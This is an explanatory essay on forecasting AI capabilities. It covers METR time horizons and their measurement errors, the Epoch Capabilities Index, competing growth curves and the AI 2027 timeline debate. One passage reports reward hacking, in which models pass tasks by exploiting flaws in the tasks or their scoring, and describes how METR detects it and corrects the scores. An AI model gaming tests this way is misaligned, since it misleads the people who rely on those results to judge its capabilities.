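The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. It also added open-ended tasks, on which models are still weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

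If a working week is 40 hours, this result fits the recent trend fairly well. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in late September. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would have been about 31 hours when the update came out. The intervals are wide and the tasks had changed, so the result only slightly favours the faster rate.

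### When would the line reach a month of work?

Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour working month takes a 13.9-fold increase, which is 3.8 doublings. The 80% horizon has further to go. Growing from 70 minutes to 167 hours is a 143-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 gives these dates:

| Success rate | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
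|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 days | 3.8 | January 2027 |
| 50% | 131 days | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| 50% | 7 months | 3.8 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 131 days | 7.2 | August 2028 |
| 80% | 7 months | 7.2 | April 2030 |

The June 2027 date falls about a year before the start of Kwa and colleagues' range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. But requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 14 months, more than switching to the slower doubling time does. A year earlier, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) had calculated the same lag. It found that AI would need two more doublings, or 14 months at the pace then, to do 80% of the time what it could already do half the time. For Opus 4.6 the gap has widened to more than three doublings, but each doubling now takes less time.

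The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, a horizon that doubles every 131 days would reach a working month in November 2027. If it was 66 hours, the high end, the horizon would have reached a working month in July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about a week in November. A projection that starts from 40 hours on the day of the November update, and uses the update's 3.6-month doubling time, reaches a working month in early July 2027.

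These dates all depend on the line staying straight on a logarithmic chart. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. The January revision had 31 such tasks, with measured times for only five. Researchers estimated the times for the rest.

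Those estimates are rough. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared estimated with measured times and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. These errors also bias the results. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit.

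To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR did not trust the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%, so a few extremely long estimates do not explain the result.

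Another choice makes the horizons too short. METR discards failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

A task's measured length also depends on whom METR times. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to a 12-hour task, an experienced employee could finish it in between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The contractors' times aren't wrong, but a manager should think of a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a newcomer's work.

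These errors don't change the doubling time much if they are similar for short and long tasks, because they then shift the trend line without changing its slope. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even when the horizons more than doubled. Kwa and colleagues had also trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all models' scores together.

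An error that affects only the long tasks matters more, especially when growth is measured over a short period. Suppose that the horizon of Opus 4.6 is really 6 hours instead of 12 and the estimates for earlier models are right. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon would then have doubled 6.7 times instead of 7.7, making the doubling time 15% longer. From o3 to Opus 4.6, a period of less than ten months, it would have doubled 1.6 times instead of 2.6. The doubling time over that period would rise from 115 days to about 190, which is close to the old trend. The long-run growth is therefore much better established than the recent acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned that errors in the long tasks could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

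ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could not be tested with the available data. If so, the human times for the hard tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

### Which tasks, and which successes?

The reanalysis on LessWrong varied the human times but kept METR's tasks. Changing the tasks can alter the doubling time by more than 10%, as the January revision showed. That revision lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It has no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

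A different collection of software tasks can give a very different rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of problems from public software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for the models of 2024. They suspect that the human times supplied with SWE-bench Verified are too short for the easier problems, because those times are for an engineer who already knows the software. They also scored METR's tasks for messiness on 16 features, such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

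METR found that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train on them. When METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, each rated at eight hours, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the successes legitimate.

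A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for signs of this in the attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary. The January revision also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could plausibly change a top model's time horizon as much as leaving out the public tasks did.

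### Models that outgrow the tests

By March 2026, METR's suite had few hard tasks left. Cotra reported that, of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

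Failures on easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it, the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

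METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to such mistakes. These curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model and put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Starting from that figure would delay the June 2027 date by only about ten weeks. The choice of curve matters much more for a decision that depends on whether a particular model has passed 10 hours than for a forecast of when models will reach a working month.

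Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, helps with this problem, but Cotra doubts that human working time still measures difficulty once tasks take weeks. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time, whereas two people can hardly split up fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. METR already applies this reasoning to simple cases, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

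If most long projects can be divided in this way, AI systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by assigning the parts to copies of themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

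Projects that take a month or more also tend to involve other people, but none of the tasks behind METR's original trend required a model to consult anyone. A 167-hour horizon therefore would not show whether an AI could do a month's work alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

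## How are many benchmarks combined into one capability score?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's existing results on many benchmarks into a single score. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI therefore avoids the expense of creating new tasks and timing people on them, which METR must do whenever models become too capable for its current tasks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper funded by Google DeepMind and co-written by two of its researchers, though Epoch AI alone owns the index.

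### Why a single benchmark makes a poor trend line

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came out in October 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it in March 2023. Scores rose even faster on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while its successor Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through the first two results would soon have passed 100%, and the test can now show almost no further progress.

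A test that is too hard also can't be used to distinguish between models. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Designers can't easily build one benchmark that covers the whole range of ability either. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is precise but only over a narrow range. Varying their difficulty widely covers more of the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

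### Item response theory

To link tests of different difficulty, Epoch uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Its basic formula is:

p = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In educational testing, p is the chance that a student answers a question correctly. Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question, so p is the share of the marks that a model is expected to get. The model's ability, θ, and the benchmark's difficulty, b, are on the same scale. The benchmark's discrimination, a, determines how steeply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ, which METR also uses, gives an expected score of 50% when ability equals difficulty.

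Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at 145.4 and its discrimination at 0.21. If each new model were ten points more capable than the last, the formula would predict these scores:

| Ability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1% | |
| 135 | 10% | 9 |
| 145 | 48% | 38 |
| 155 | 88% | 40 |
| 165 | 98% | 10 |

Ability rises at a constant pace, but someone who saw only the scores might think that AI progress had suddenly sped up and then stalled.

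In METR's curve, a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Epoch has no human times and infers difficulty from the models' scores alone. Fithian notes that doing without an outside quantity such as human time lets Epoch combine many more benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

### Stitching two benchmarks together

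The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

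Those two models and two mathematics benchmarks are enough to build a miniature index. The formula can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b), where the left side is the log-odds of the score. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. Their log-odds are −2.59 and 1.90. That is a rise of 4.49 over 20 points of ability, so the discrimination is 4.49/20, or 0.22. GPT-5 is then 8.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, which must be 141.5. The same steps work for the easier tiers of FrontierMath:

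| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | GPT-5 (150) | Discrimination | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 7% | 87% | 0.22 | 141.5 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 1% | 25% | 0.17 | 156.3 |

Either test is now enough to place a third model on the scale. Grok 4 scored 84% on OTIS Mock AIME, which puts it at 148.9. For a model at that level, the formula predicts a score of 22% on FrontierMath. Grok 4 actually scored 12%, which by itself would put it at 144.9. When the two tests give different results, the best estimate is between the two. An early version of the index, fitted to 39 benchmarks, put Grok 4 at 145.9.

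The 1% score is the least reliable number in the table because anything from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%. Across that range, FrontierMath's discrimination would fall from 0.21 to 0.15. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

The full index estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models. For example, Llama 2 was tested on GSM8K, GPT-4 on GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, so GPT-4 links the other two. With only these three benchmarks the link would be weak, because GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch needs benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to strengthen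 it.

Because Epoch estimates everything together, adding results for some models can change another model's index. Each benchmark also counts as one question, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

### What is a ten-point gain?

How much a ten-point gain changes a model's score depends on the benchmark. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a discrimination of only 0.08, so the same gain raises the expected score from 39% to 59%. On a saturated benchmark, it makes almost no difference. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so ten points meant tasks about four times as long.

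Epoch reports each score with a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their scores. For the others, the width depends on how many tests a model took and how steep those tests' curves are. Epoch initially assumes that scores near the middle of a benchmark typically miss the curve by about 10 percentage points. The ARC-AGI curve rises by about 5 percentage points per index point at its steepest, so one ARC-AGI result would locate a model to within about 3 index points either way, compared with about 8 for one WeirdML result. Averaging four tests with independent errors would halve these margins, to about 1.6 and 4 points.

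Small gaps between models' scores therefore mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Each score is close enough to the next that the models' true order could be different.

Two models with the same index can also have very different strengths. In Epoch's early data, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Falcon-40B both had an index of about 104, but the first scored 66% on GSM8K and the second 25%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four abilities instead of one. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while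 human experts still led on "fluid intelligence". A single index averages over such differences, which matter for judging what work AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Steady or explosive?

The index and the time horizon give very different impressions of the same models. The ECI figures for the first three models below come from the early version of the index.

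| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 144 | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 40 hours |

The index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The time horizon rose by about 3.5 hours and then by about 36 hours. The second advance was therefore two thirds as large as the first when measured by the index, but about ten times as large when measured by the time horizon. Over time, the index climbs in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards.

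Benchmark scores can't show which picture is right. Suppose someone replaces ability θ with a new quantity T = 2^(θ/5), which doubles with every five index points, much as the time horizon does. Converting difficulty in the same way, to B = 2^(b/5), turns the formula into:

p = T^k / (T^k + B^k), where k = 5a/ln 2

Using θ or T gives exactly the same predicted score for each model on each benchmark, so a steady rise in θ and an exponential rise in T describe the same results.

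Epoch says that, in theory, a ten-point jump on its scale is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This depends on the choice of a logistic curve, on which raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in ability as raising it from 73% to 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain one and a half times as large as the second. The two versions did about equally well in cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

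Hours are a real unit, but they measure human time rather than capability. METR's staff were up to 18 times faster than its contractors on some problems, but few people would call the staff 18 times as capable.

One reply is that a scale can be useful without being natural if it predicts results that weren't used to build it. The index does this fairly well. Epoch's researchers fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both measures. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Since the researchers chose the models at random, this mostly tests whether the index can fill gaps between known models.

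GPT-6 Astra is a small test of whether the five-point rule predicts forward in time, because the rule was published before the model existed. The model is 16 points above GPT-5, which under the rule means 3.2 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours, that gives 33 hours, reasonably close to the reported working week. One model with a wide margin of error can't prove the rule.

Changing the scale doesn't change the models' ranking as long as higher ability still gets a higher score, but changing the benchmarks may. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the general index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering alone.

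Changing the scale also leaves forecast dates unchanged, provided the forecaster converts both the curve and the target. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes just over two doublings, or about ten index points. A straight line on the index therefore reaches 176 on the same date that the equivalent exponential curve reaches 167 hours.

Claims that progress has sped up need more care. If the index gains 10 points one year and 20 the next, its growth rate has doubled, and the doubling time of the corresponding time horizon has halved. This comparison assumes that the logistic curve is right for every benchmark and that newer benchmarks don't stretch the scale, but it doesn't depend on which two numbers Epoch gave its anchor models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* relies on the same assumptions when it reports an acceleration since 2024. If the time horizon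 is plotted in hours, a steepening curve is not evidence of a speed-up, because the curve steepens even when the doubling time is constant.

Researchers can check whether a finding depends on a particular index by substituting another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimated how fast better models reduce demand for existing ones. Its estimates using the ECI and its own index were within 3% of each other. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluation in academic papers, two main results kept their direction when another index replaced the ECI. These checks show that the choice of benchmarks mattered little to those findings. They don't establish a natural unit of ability, because the indices could all space out ability in the same arbitrary way.

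Ratios between scores depend on where a scale sets zero, so they don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI, but 46% higher on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande.

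## Does the trend continue straight, level off or speed up?

With any measure, the forecast depends on the curve used to extend it. The default is a straight line, drawn through the index itself or through the logarithm of the time horizon. Joel Becker, in *Straight lines on graphs*, defends this default from experience rather than theory. He writes that most people who now trust straight lines began as sceptics, but found that the lines predicted AI development better than their own repeated guesses did.

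Becker, a METR researcher, also starts from the assumption that AI's horizons for different abilities grow at a similar pace, doubling every three to seven months, even where AI is still weak. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, for example, are far shorter than those for software but have grown at a similar rate. He considers the assumption a helpful starting point, not literally true. We can't tell from past data when the pattern will fail, and the trend seems to have changed pace once already, in 2024.

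### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether that bend was real using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The pace never changes |
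| Two straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, at whatever date fits best |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
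| Hyperbola | The measure becomes infinite on a particular date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the error on later ones, then added one more data point to the fitted set and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch chose in advance. Epoch did this with four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another spread progress evenly between releases so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

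Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had turned out to matter when it sorted the models into two groups. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have had a separate trend for reasoning models to extend.

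It is also uncertain when the trend sped up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models came out.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend in the trend hard to detect. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

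This fits one of Becker's doubts about the 2024 bend. He suspects that the tasks most useful for measuring the best models increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on, because both need cheap automatic scoring. If so, the measured progress would be real but cover a narrowing range of work. He also points out that some of METR's hardest tasks let the AI check its score an unlimited number of times, and that about 20 effective data points are too few to rule out chance.

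### Where the newest models fall

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines to the ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. By the rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate for models since 2023, and 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months. If the slower line had continued, the best model of November 2026 would have scored about 146, slightly below what o3 scored in April 2025.

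| Model | Date | ECI | Reasoning line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 |

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend. The model represented about six months of progress in two on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but outside estimates put it close to the ECI trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend line.

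The next releases gave little sign of a speed-up. Fable 5 was half a point above the line in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was two points below it in July. By mid-August no model had beaten Fable 5, and the line had risen two points above the record, which could have been taken for a plateau. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which the line reaches in late September. In November Epoch AI announced that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a score the line would not reach until April 2027.

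Fable 5.2 is at the top edge of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that date, which runs from about 164 to 174. About one new record in twenty should land above such an interval by chance. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because Epoch has changed the statistical model behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in later figures. A shift of about one point would not explain a gap of six points, but one model is not enough to establish a new slope.

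### The case for levelling off

No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, and many technologies follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point and then flattens. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models and found that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They aimed to show that a plateau fitted the data as plausibly as continued exponential growth, and did not claim to have proved that AI would plateau.

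Ge and colleagues' sigmoid missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But they fitted the sigmoid to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to their logarithms. Fitting in minutes gives a three-minute error the same weight for every model, although three minutes is more than half of GPT-4's horizon and about 2% of GPT-5's. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different scales make the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

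A simple sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The paper's curve has that point in mid-2025, when the longest horizons were roughly two hours on METR's scale at the time, so it levels off at about four hours. METR's new tasks later raised the estimates for recent models by about half, which would put the ceiling near six hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the date printed on the paper, and its 12-hour horizon was about twice that higher ceiling. By November the best horizons were about a working week.

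The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and the boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. It puts the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, AI advances through a series of technologies, each taking over as the previous one levels off, and growth ends unless researchers find another. Aircraft speed records followed this pattern, with jets replacing propellers and the last type of engine eventually reaching its limit.

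The paper includes a proof that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows roughly exponentially and then flattens. But in that simplified version, growth also slows at every inflection point. If three components each grow tenfold a year, their product grows a thousandfold a year, then a hundredfold once the first is exhausted, then tenfold once the second is. This conflicts with METR's doubling times, which became shorter after 2024, meaning that growth sped up. The fitted model avoids the conflict by counting reasoning only for models that have it.

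The second model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattens only after that. Extending METR's original line from o3 gives a horizon of about 13 hours in mid-November, or 20 on the revised scale, but the measured horizon was about 40 hours. Measured horizons have so far exceeded both models' forecasts. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the original claim and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

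METR rejects sigmoid fits for a more general reason, which is that the left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. When the data cover only that half, tiny differences in them lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Alexander's 22%

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander replies to the sigmoid paper. He accepts that all exponentials eventually flatten but sees no reason why they should do so just when someone analyses them. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would, but both trends mostly continued.

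He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who lacks that understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a process typically continues for about as long as it has lasted so far. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the median estimate is that it will last seven more. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

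That figure follows from the single assumption that the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life. If the trend ends within two years, its total length will be less than 7 + 2 = 9 years, so more than 7/9 of it has already passed. A random moment has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of falling in the last 2/9 of the trend.

The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander's seven years cover rapid progress in general. The faster pace began only in about September 2024, so by November 2026 it had lasted 2.2 years. The same rule gives a chance of 2/(2.2 + 2), or 48%, that this pace changes within two years. The rule doesn't distinguish a slowdown from a further speed-up. It also assumes that nobody knows anything else relevant, but forecasters know a good deal about chip supply and spending. Alexander's stronger point is that people who predict a plateau should say what will cause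 it.

### The case for speeding up

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. The scenario came with a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon and gave about 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

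The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that such a curve always becomes infinite on a fixed date. Suppose the doubling time is now 129 days and shrinks by a tenth at each doubling. The doublings take 129 days, then 116, then 104, and the total of all of them is:

129 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 129/(1 − 0.9) = 1,290 days

Infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. In the table, the starting horizon is 12 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

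| Doublings | Horizon | Days needed at a constant 129 | Days needed if each doubling is a tenth shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 129 | 129 |
| 5 | 384 hours | 645 | 528 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 1,290 | 840 |
| 20 | 6,300 working years | 2,580 | 1,133 |
| 40 | 6.6 billion working years | 5,160 | 1,271 |

The sum does not include the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the AI 2027 model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

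The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this test changes the starting horizon but should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. In the example above, an AI whose horizon was ten doublings shorter would have a doubling time of 370 days, and the curve would reach infinity after 3,700 days instead of 1,290. That answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the 10% still needs a justification.

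The project gives two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build one, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, very long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills for month-long projects may need to learn little more for year-long ones.

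titotal doubts the second argument, because an amateur with tutorials can get through a week's work but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. A reader of Todd's article made a similar objection: junior developers who can finish tasks lasting several weeks don't thereby become able to lead projects lasting years. The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it says little about when the curve starts to bend. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, expects the effect to become substantial when tasks take weeks to months. The best models have only just reached that range, so earlier data could hardly have shown it.

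In the critique, titotal found a bug that had moved the forecast's median date forward by nine months. According to the AI Futures Project, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project defends publishing the model by arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. It now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more weight because of the conceptual arguments, not the data.

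### Why a few years of data can't separate the curves

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points of early 2025. Both had three adjustable parameters, and both matched the data almost perfectly. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The two fastest had the 80% horizon passing six working weeks in mid-2026, which did not happen. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

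The curves are hard to tell apart because they stay close together for so long. In the example with a 129-day doubling time, the horizon grows 16-fold in 444 days on the accelerating curve, compared with 11-fold at a constant doubling time. The two horizons then differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. The curves take about 840 days to differ by that much. Testing several models narrows the uncertainty unless errors in the long tasks shift all their results in the same direction.

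### Was the speed-up a one-off?

The pace since 2024 might be temporary even if no ceiling is near. Kwa and colleagues suggested in their original paper that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. Once reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training budgets, the rising cost of scaling it up would cause such a slowdown.

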